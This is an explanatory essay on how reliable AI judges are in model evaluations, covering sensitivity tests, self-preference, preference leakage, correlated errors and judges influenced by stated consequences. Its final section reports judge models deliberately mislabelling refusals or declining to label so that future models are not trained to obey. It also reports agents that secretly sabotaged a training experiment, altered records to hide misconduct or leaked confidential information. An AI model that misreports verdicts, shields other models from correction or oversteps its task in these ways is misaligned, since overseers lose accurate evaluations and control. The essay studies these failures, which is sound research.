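A judge that scores one transcript at a time, as Petri's does, can't favour the first of two answers. It could still give a better score to a long or neatly formatted reply, but both studies used pairs of answers, so they don't show how much length or formatting would affect a sycophancy score.

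### Whether the verdict changes when the meaning does

A judge could ignore order, length and formatting completely and still be useless, for example if it gave every answer a 5.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two things:

*S* = P(verdict stays the same, after an edit that should not affect it)

*R* = P(verdict changes, after an edit that should change it)

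They call *S* invariance and *R* sensitivity. The judge that always gives a 5 has a perfect *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0. A judge that changes its verdict after every edit has an *R* of 1 and an *S* of 0. Neither has to understand the text, and averaging the two measures would give both judges 0.5. So a researcher needs to report both *S* and *R*.

The judges in this study had to decide whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One of the examples is "The method may improve performance in this basin". Suppose that this is exactly what the evidence supports, and change one thing at a time:

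- **"In this basin, the method may improve performance."** Only the word order has changed, so the verdict should stay the same.
- **"The method may improve performance in all basins."** The claim now covers more places than anyone studied. This is a change in *scope*, and the verdict should change.
- **"The method improves performance in this basin."** The claim covers the same place but no longer allows for doubt. This is a change in *strength*, and the verdict should change here too.

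Language models wrote and checked the edits, but people decided which ones made a sentence claim too much. Three annotators read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original, and any two of them agreed on 85% of pairs on average. They agreed about equally often on changes in scope (90%) and strength (89%). In an earlier version, Chen and colleagues had used a language model to filter out edits that didn't widen the claim, but it rejected all 12 strength edits. Each time, it detected the change in wording but judged it unimportant. Keeping this filter would have limited the test to edits that a model could already recognize as widening the claim.

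Chen and colleagues then had seven judges give graded scores, and chose the cut-offs between verdicts so that every judge had an *S* of at least 0.90. On average, the judges changed their verdict after about 5% of the harmless edits (*S* = 0.945) and 32% of the meaningful ones (*R* = 0.319). They were responding to meaning, but they missed about two-thirds of the meaningful edits.

| Judge | *S* | *R* for scope | *R* for strength |
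|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

The two judges with the highest *S* had the lowest sensitivity, so a researcher who tested only for unwanted reactions would have picked the two worst judges. Repeatability was also a poor guide. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same grade every time it reread a sentence but missed 59% of the meaningful changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its grade only 41% of the time but noticed more of these changes than any other judge.

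All seven judges detected changes in scope more often than changes in strength, by 0.383 to 0.262 on average, although the difference for Llama 4 Scout was negligible. The 95% interval for the average gap is 0.052 to 0.189. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap because deleting a word like "may" leaves a fluent sentence with no sign of the change. Their results for individual edits don't fit that explanation very well. Judges detected only 21% of deleted hedges, but they also detected only 23.5% of added words like "substantially", which are visible in the text. They detected 38% of edits that deleted a condition under which the effect had occurred, which also count as changes in strength, and 30% of edits that extended a claim to a wider population, which count as changes in scope. The judges may be more sensitive to words about where and when a claim applies than to words about how certain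 or how large the effect is.

These figures may not apply to other judges, because most of the seven tested are small or inexpensive models, and the strongest, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much better than the average. A judge may also detect a change without moving its grade far enough to cross the cut-off. *S* is probably too high, because it covers only formatting, word order and formality. The researchers had meant to include added length, but couldn't use those edits because the annotators couldn't agree on whether the padded sentences claimed more than the originals.

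If the weakness extends to conversations, it would affect tests of sycophancy. Suppose the target tells Dana that her budget leaves out the rent, then, once she is hurt, says that it *might* leave out *some* costs. The target has weakened its criticism while still discussing the same budget. A judge that overlooks such shifts would score the conversation as if the target had kept its criticism unchanged.

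### What agreement with labels can hide

The usual comparisons with human labels don't reveal how much judges miss, and Chen and colleagues argue that the label sets are part of the reason. They trained simple classifiers to predict the labels in five public sets from the surface of the answers, without the questions. One used only length, another used counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and the third used short strings of characters.

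Four of the sets consist of pairs, and on those the best classifier picked the preferred answer between 55% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (The fifth, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure.) The highest result, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. The 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people is 35 points above chance but only about 18 points above a classifier with no understanding of the text, although the pairs were not exactly the same.

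This means that an AI judge that went by appearance would get part of the way to a good score, and the agreement figure would not show this. It doesn't prove that AI judges do go by appearance. Nor does it prove that people vote on appearance, since better answers may also tend to be longer and better organised.

Such clues are hard to remove. RewardBench requires the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one, to keep judges from succeeding by favouring long answers. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Surface clues come closest to chance on RM-Bench, at 54.7%. Its answers are written at three levels of styling and compared in every combination, so style is little help in identifying the right one. Surface clues were most predictive in a collection of scientific claims that some of the same researchers had built earlier, where the way a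 program generated each text also determined its label. The surface classifier was right 99.6% of the time on this collection, so near-perfect agreement with the labels would not be evidence that a judge had understood the claims.

### How much of a verdict the rubric explains

A researcher can also ask whether the judge follows its own instructions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judge compares two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gives an overall verdict on a five-point scale. If the rubric governs the verdict, the five scores should largely predict it. The researchers fitted the equation

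overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

and a more flexible version that allows the criteria to interact. They then calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained.

| Judge | Share of variation unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
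| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that the judges don't apply the rubric, but the judges may be applying it with different weights for different questions. The instructions told them to consider how much each criterion matters for the question at hand, and correctness should count for more in a proof than in a poem. Suppose a judge goes entirely by correctness on half the questions and entirely by style on the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and equally variable, an equation with one fixed set of weights will leave 50% of the variation unexplained, even though the judge followed its instructions.

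This probably isn't the main explanation, because the rank correlation between scores was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If an answer that scores well on style nearly always scores well on correctness too, it makes little difference which of the two the judge uses. The researchers recorded "no preference" when they couldn't read the judge's output, which may have contributed.

Good answers tend to be good in several ways, but correlations above 0.93 between the criteria suggest that the judges formed a general impression and based all five scores on it. A company that reads such scores as five separate findings has learned much less than it thinks. The same could happen when a judge scores a transcript on dozens of criteria at once, as Petri's judge can. For example, a target that is rude to the user might also get a worse score for honesty. These four judges are old and fairly weak,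 though, and newer ones may separate the criteria better.

None of this is visible in the published ranking. Once the benchmark had converted the verdicts into a single rating for each model, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the ratings. Combining many verdicts averages out their erratic parts, so the ranking looks orderly even when the individual verdicts are hard to explain.

### Answers the judge cannot check

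Some verdicts require the judge to determine whether an answer is correct. JudgeBench tests this with pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on it chose the correct answer in 64.5% to 96.4% of cases.

The lower figure is worse than it looks, because guessing gives 50%. If a judge knows the answer for a share *k* of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

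*k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2

Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy of 66.4% then corresponds to a *k* of about 33%, as if it had known the answer to one question in three.

Judges that struggle with the questions also depend more on the order of the answers. Swapping the answers changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which chose correctly in 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs, changed its verdict on only 2% of those pairs. A verdict that changes when the answers are swapped is therefore a warning that the question may be too hard for the judge.

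Swapping the order of the answers leaves many errors undetected. If Llama 3.3 70B never declares a tie, the 25% of pairs on which its choice changed with the order contribute about 13 points to its accuracy, because it is right in one of the two orders. The other 54 points come from pairs on which it chose correctly both times. That leaves about 21% of pairs on which it chose the wrong answer in both orders. Something about those answers consistently led the model to choose them.

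A reference answer can help a judge, as it did when Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own worked solutions to mathematics questions. But Feuer and colleagues cite work by Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,200 model answers that people had marked for correctness and showed that the quality of the reference can affect a judge's performance.

Faulty reference answers lower the scores of the best models most. Suppose 10% of the reference answers are wrong, the judge always follows them, and the target never makes the same mistake as the reference. A target that is right 98% of the time will score 0.98 × 0.9, or about 88%. A target that is right half the time will score 45%. The stronger target loses about 10 points and the weaker one 5, so the faulty references narrow the gap between them.

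Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found faulty references when they tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They had decided against an AI judge because they thought it would add another source of error. Instead, they rewrote each problem to have a numerical answer. For example, when the answer was a formula for how often a hypothetical particle turns into light, they supplied the particle's mass and speed and asked for the resulting number. An agent can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, but its value can be compared directly with the expert's.

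At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to have got several problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts who had written those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution matched the model's answer, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50. If, say, five faulty solutions had gone unnoticed, it would have scored 44, and readers would have concluded that it failed about one problem in eight.

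An AI judge would not have prevented this. If it had been given the experts' original solutions and told to follow them, it would have marked the correct answers wrong, and its marks would have agreed perfectly with the experts' own. To do better, it would have had to solve the problem itself and trust its own result over the expert's. That is risky when the judge is often wrong, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert up to a day.

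The errors came to light because a strong model disagreed with the experts and somebody checked why. If a model had made the same mistake as the expert, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check. Asking for numerical answers still left some ambiguity. After the final runs, the researchers discovered that they had not fully specified the conventions in two problems, and had to accept more than one answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also describes broken evaluations, which experts uncovered when they re-graded models' answers, and reports that the leading physics benchmarks are nearly saturated.

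Experts can eventually agree on the answer to a physics problem, but a judge looking for sabotage in a target's research code usually has no reference solution and has to find the flaw itself. A judge that can't follow the code will pass a well-hidden flaw as honest work. It may also mistake an unfamiliar but correct method for sabotage. Researchers can plant flaws in code they understand well and measure how often the judge misses them, but this tests the judge only on flaws that a person could think of.

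## Judges related to the models they judge

A judge is also likely to miss a mistake it would have made itself. This is especially concerning when the judge is closely related to the model it judges, as when a company uses its previous model to test a new one.

Suppose the café company has its chat model judge its own conversations with Dana. The model might score them leniently because it recognises its own writing, or because it favours writing of that kind. Researchers call this *self-preference*. The company could use another company's model as the judge, but if it trained its chat model on that judge's output, the judge may favour the replies because they resemble its own. This is *preference leakage*. And if both models miss that Dana's budget leaves out the rent, the judge will rate the chat model's praise as deserved. Such *correlated errors* also occur between models from different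 companies.

Comparing a related judge's scores with an unrelated judge's scores on the same transcripts can reveal self-preference and preference leakage, because the related judge's scores will be unusually high. This comparison may not reveal correlated errors, because the unrelated judge may make the same mistakes. To find those, a researcher needs transcripts whose correct verdicts are already known.

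### A judge's own writing

The best-known early study is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 correctly identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when the other was by a person or one of the other two models.

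The models also favoured their own summaries, and differences in quality can't fully explain this. If GPT-4's summaries were better than GPT-3.5's, both models should prefer them at about the same rate. If that rate were 70%, GPT-4 would prefer its own summaries 70% of the time and GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time, for a total of 100%. For each pair of models in the study, the total was more than 100%.

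Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Five hundred examples raised accuracy above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fitted the same trend. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, though the researchers acknowledge it isn't proof. They also labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other set, or for Llama 2 on either set.

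The models found it much harder to recognize their own summaries when they saw only one summary at a time. Only GPT-4 of the three could still do it, and even GPT-4 nearly always denied having written the text. Petri's judge also reads one transcript at a time, so self-recognition may be less of a problem there, although current judges are far more capable than these three models.

Gupta and colleagues, who developed Bloom, asked models to pick the best of several options, one of which was attributed to the model itself. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason, it favoured its own option less often, with the largest drop between medium and high reasoning. It more often noted the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own work, rather than spreading its choices more evenly over the other options.

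A judge that declines to evaluate a related model because of a conflict of interest is right to do so, but the company is left without a verdict on the model it wanted to test. This safeguard also works only if the judge can identify which model wrote the work. A judge that favours a familiar style without recognising its source would see no conflict of interest and no reason to decline.

### When the judge's own answers are better

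A strong model that usually picks its own answers may be right to do so. How often it picks them therefore reflects both the quality of its answers and any bias toward them.

One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models. A judge from each family compared answers from all four on 194 prompts, in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures favouritism within a family rather than strict self-preference. The figures are the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win:

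| Family | Its answers, judged by its own family | Other families' answers, same judge | Its answers, judged by other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62% | 46% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 | 54% | 49% | 46% |
| Yi 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 42% |

Comparing the first column of figures with the last shows that Qwen, Gemma and Yi each favoured their own family by about 8 points, and Llama favoured its own by about 3. Comparing the first two columns, which uses only each judge's own verdicts, would make Qwen look heavily biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi perfectly fair. That comparison doesn't account for the quality of the answers, and Qwen's were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Other judges gave Yi's answers only 42%, so the Yi judge's 50% was generous.

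The judges may have favoured answers from their own model family because the text was familiar. On average, a judge assigned each token (a word or part of a word) in those answers about twice the probability it assigned to tokens in other families' answers. Adjusting for this in the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity caused the favouritism, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

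The effect is probably stronger than these averages suggest, because on 55% of pairs the judges changed their verdict when the order of the answers changed. Those pairs count as ties, which hides any favouritism in them. The models are small and fairly old, though, and the effect may differ in size for current ones.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies the same principle to medical answers by comparing how different judges rank the same response. This can reveal self-preference even in a model whose answers usually rank poorly.

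Another approach is to compare answers of equal quality. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The bias score is

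bias = P(picks its own answer in both orders) − P(picks a designated answer by another model in both orders)

where the second probability comes from pairs in which neither answer is the judge's own. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, for a score of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own only 19% of the time, against 42%, for a score of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had scores close to zero.

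More capable models were not reliably less biased. DeepSeek V3-0324 had almost no bias, but when one answer was clearly better, it chose that answer 82% of the time, compared with 87% for LongCat and 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company therefore can't assume that the most capable judge will be impartial.

The method relies on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers are equal in quality, but their scores correlated at only 0.66. If those two models overrate Claude's answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been right to prefer the alternatives. Human experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

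Yang, Hu and colleagues also intended the baseline to remove general style preferences, but it doesn't fully do so. Suppose a judge likes bullet points and always uses them, as do half of the other models, and has no preference when both answers or neither have them. It will pick its own answer in the 50% of pairs where the other model's answer has no bullet points. In the baseline pairs, it will pick the designated answer only 25% of the time, when that answer has bullet points and its rival doesn't. The judge therefore gets a bias score of +0.25, even though it treats everyone's bullet points alike.

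Keeping the answer fixed doesn't solve this either, because a Qwen judge may have the same preferences as other Qwen models. Shared preferences inflate the score just as favouritism would, but they need a different remedy. If a company's judge gives higher scores to its target model's formatting, giving all answers the same formatting might help, but hiding which model wrote them won't.

The researchers reduced the bias by having the judge pick the better answer on each of five criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and choosing the answer that won on most of them. Across four strongly biased models, bias fell by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. Asking the judge for an explanation before its verdict did not reliably reduce bias.

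When questions have correct answers, a researcher can measure self-preference by how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer. Even this can mislead, because a judge that got a question wrong probably can't judge other answers to it well either. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares this rate with how often the judge votes for a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

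### Training on the judge's output

Developers often train a model on text from a stronger one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the stronger model favours its student when it acts as a judge. They gave the same 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against each other.

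This design controls for quality, since two judges score the same pair of students. Suppose GPT-4o says that its student wins 60% of the time, while Gemini says that GPT-4o's student wins 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is a fifth above it. The leakage score is the average of this excess for the two judges, which would be 20% if Gemini were equally generous to its own student. These are the scores for two student models, averaged over two sets of questions:

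| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage is widespread, but all the high leakage scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave nearly the same judgments of the student models trained on each other's output. Their preferences may be so similar that both favor text from either model, in which case replacing one judge with the other would not remove the bias.

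The leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the judge, and it was stronger on subjective questions. The judges were also poor at recognising their students' writing, so telling a judge to be impartial towards its own students would probably help little.

Outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, but the company can check for leakage. Suppose its old model was not trained on the judge's output and its new model was. The judge measures a sycophancy rate of 30% for the old model and 18% for the new one, while an unrelated judge measures 36% and 33%. The unrelated judge's higher rates are no cause for concern, but it measures an improvement of only 3 points instead of 12. Leakage could explain the difference, but so could a real improvement that the unrelated judge doesn't detect. The company would need people to read some of the transcripts to find out.

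### Mistakes in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

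Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those related to it, and underrated more accurate ones.

For example, suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A weaker target gets 30 wrong, including 15 of the judge's 20, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 9 of those 15. The judge marks as correct the 65 answers that both got right and the 9 shared mistakes, for a score of 74 when the true score is 70. A stronger target gets only 10 wrong, including 8 of the judge's 20, and shares 5 of the judge's wrong answers. The judge marks 78 right answers and 5 shared mistakes as correct, for a score of 83 when the true score is 90. The measured gap between the targets is therefore 9 points instead of 20.

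In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied judges that marked free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the same questions in multiple-choice form, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

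Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models with a version of kappa that sets expected agreement to that of two independent models with the same accuracies. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, including models from other families. After controlling for the models' true accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score were between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because the researchers couldn't make a model less similar to the judge without changing its abilities.

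They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. If that trend continues, AI judges will become more likely to share the blind spots of the models they judge, just as companies come to rely on AI judges more.

### What a panel is worth

An obvious remedy is to use several judges from different companies and average their scores. How much this helps depends on whether they make different mistakes. If each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at *r*, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of

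σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

With *m* independent judges it would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 3 ÷ 2.2, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation, *r*, cannot raise this number above 1 ÷ *r*, so even a hundred of them would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent judges.

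That correlation is realistic for current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, their errors correlated at 0.60. The judges averaged 71% accuracy there, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

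Some of the correlation may come from faulty labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong, so the judges appear to fail together. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and three judges are each right 95% of the time with independent errors. Their measured accuracy would be about 91%, and their errors would appear to correlate at 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had a small effect on weaker judges, but those judges made so many real errors that a few false ones made little difference.

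Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 between three Gemini models. A panel that mixed leading models with weak ones had more varied errors, making it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote on RewardBench was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges. The effective number of judges measures how much averaging reduces random error, and it can be high even when the judges are poor.

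Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar results with nine judges from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Many of the items are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with the majority isn't always mistaken. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

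AI judges can share biases as well as wrong answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. AI judges' ratings tended to match what a model had said about itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Using AI judges to check whether models describe themselves accurately would therefore give falsely reassuring results, and adding more AI judges would not correct them. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeat nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a cheaper and faster alternative for applying rubrics.

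Petri 2.0's panel consisted of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of favouritism. If only Claude Opus 4.5 favoured Claude models, scoring them 0.09 too low for deception, the average would be 0.03 too low. That still leaves an advantage that targets from companies without a judge on the panel don't get. Grok 4 was one such target, and it stood out for deceiving users. Favouritism is unlikely to be the main reason, because Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them.

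Because all three judges scored every transcript, researchers could use the same data to measure favouritism. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5 gives Claude models an average deception score of 0.10 and the other two judges give them 0.15. For targets unrelated to any of the judges, the figures are 0.28 and 0.30. Claude Opus 4.5 is then 0.02 more lenient in general, so 0.03 of the 0.05 gap on Claude models is favouritism.

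The panel helps much less with correlated errors. Anthropic's report on Petri 2.0 doesn't state how strongly the judges' errors correlate, but if the correlation was similar to the 0.56 for the newer trio, three scores per transcript provide little more information than one. The 1,086 scores for each target also come from only 362 transcripts, so they are not 1,086 separate observations. Treating them as separate can create false confidence. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote by a panel of ten weaker judges as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once.

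GPT-5.1 was also one of Petri 2.0's two interrogators, so it judged conversations that it had helped to write. If it built a scenario around a mistaken assumption, it may well have overlooked the same mistake as a judge. The other two judges could catch this, unless they shared the assumption. A company that has people read only the transcripts its judges disagree on will miss any mistakes that all the judges make, so people also need to read some transcripts that every judge cleared.

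## Judges with a stake in the verdict

A judge can also misjudge a transcript because of what its verdict will cause. Suppose the café company's judge consistently gives Dana's conversation a 7 for sycophancy. The company then tells the judge that it will withdraw any chat model that scores badly, and the judge starts giving the same conversation a 5. The transcript and the rubric haven't changed, so the judge must be responding to the threat.

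A judge acts on an *interest* if its verdict on the same transcript changes with what the verdict will cause. This definition covers only behaviour. The judge doesn't have to want anything, or mention the consequence in its reasoning. To test for an interest, a researcher keeps the transcript and the rubric fixed and varies the stated consequence. If the judge has two possible verdicts, and *V* is one of them, the effect is

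*E* = P(*V*, when the other verdict has the consequence) − P(*V*, when *V* has the consequence)

A judge that ignores consequences has an *E* of 0. Comparing the two directions is better than comparing a consequence with no consequence, because any mention of consequences might make a judge more cautious.

A researcher can instead vary the target's identity, but the results are harder to interpret. A judge told that an answer came from a famous model may score it higher because the name suggests that the answer is right.

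A judge can reasonably give some weight to the consequences of its verdicts. If a person will check every flagged transcript, a false alarm does little harm, so the judge can flag borderline cases. But when the verdicts are used to calculate a published rate, the rubric should set the threshold.

### Labels that would train future models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, after noticing errors in their own audits. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge had mislabelled transcripts in which Claude models disobeyed their operators' explicit instructions by stopping or delaying experiments that would harm fictional AI subjects.

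They chose 18 transcripts in which the target, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, refuses an instruction on ethical grounds. In ten of them, the operator wants help with experiments designed to distress AI models. In the other eight, the operator wants help with a system for surveilling citizens. The judge had to say whether the target followed its operator's instructions. Because the target refused, the correct label is "non-compliant".

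In the standard condition, the judge also read that transcripts labelled non-compliant would become negative examples in training, to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A correct label would therefore help train models not to refuse. In the reversed condition, transcripts labelled compliant would become the negative examples. In a third condition, the judge read only that it was a classifier in a company's training pipeline. These are the shares of wrong labels:

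| Judge | Correct label discourages refusals | No consequence stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% |

Reversing the consequence cut the errors to 16.7% for Mythos Preview and 3.3% for Opus 4.8, giving *E* values of 69 and 71 percentage points, respectively. The judges had read the transcripts correctly. In the reasoning that Lynch and colleagues quote, the judges acknowledge the refusal, then argue that the correct label would teach future models to obey harmful orders. Sonnet 4.6 called the task "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself".

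Judges from other companies made far fewer errors in the standard condition, with error rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy in general, because Lynch and colleagues picked subjects that Claude models often treat as morally important and did not search as hard for subjects that might sway the others. Each percentage is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from 90 verdicts on only 18 transcripts.

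The original rubric let a judge argue that a target refusing a harmful order was complying with its developer's guidelines. When Lynch and colleagues revised it to state that any refusal counts as non-compliant, however ethical, the Claude judges' rate of wrong labels fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%. But Mythos Preview then gave no usable label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it declined to give one.

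The researchers also added a formal option to decline to the original rubric. Claude judges mostly declined, and none gave the correct label. Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. These errors are the hardest to excuse, because the judge could have declined instead.

Declining to label a transcript is more honest than mislabelling it, but it can distort a rate just as badly. Suppose the target refuses its operator in 20 of 100 transcripts. The judge declines to label 15 of those 20 and labels the other 85 transcripts correctly. A company that drops the unlabelled transcripts will report a refusal rate of 5 in 85, or about 6%, when the true rate is 20%.

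The same thing happened when the verdict came at the end of a long task. Lynch and colleagues told Petri's interrogator that non-compliant targets would be retrained to stop refusing, and had it end its audit with a report and a label. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the 30 runs ended with a wrong label. One of Opus 4.6's reports described the target's refusal accurately but labelled the target compliant, so anyone counting only the labels would have missed the refusal.

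In their other case studies, Lynch and colleagues gave models ordinary work, ran each model 20 times, and used GPT-5.5 as a judge to classify the outcomes. In 11 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with a training experiment it objected to. In all 20 of its runs, DeepSeek V4 altered company records in a way that could hide a founder's misconduct. In a scenario about a misreported safety result, Claude Opus 4.7 disclosed confidential information outside the company in three runs, and in an earlier run Opus 4.5 coached a hesitant employee to do so.

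The researchers warn that they were deliberately searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. A model's low failure rate may therefore only mean that they didn't find a scenario that would have made it fail. They also worry that an AI doing research could sabotage an experiment and the judge reviewing the transcript could clear it because the judge shares its objection. They observed these two failures only in separate experiments.

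### Telling the judge what will happen to the target

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) described consequences for the target model rather than its successors. Three open models judged 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The baseline instructions described the judges only as helpful assistants. The other conditions added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be permanently removed from use, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of people.

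The largest shift in the main results was for a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. It called 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment. The researchers had expected this condition to make judges stricter, presumably because an unsafe model would reach more people, and they call the result a paradox. But a judge that favoured the model it was evaluating would also be lenient here, since leniency would help get that model deployed.

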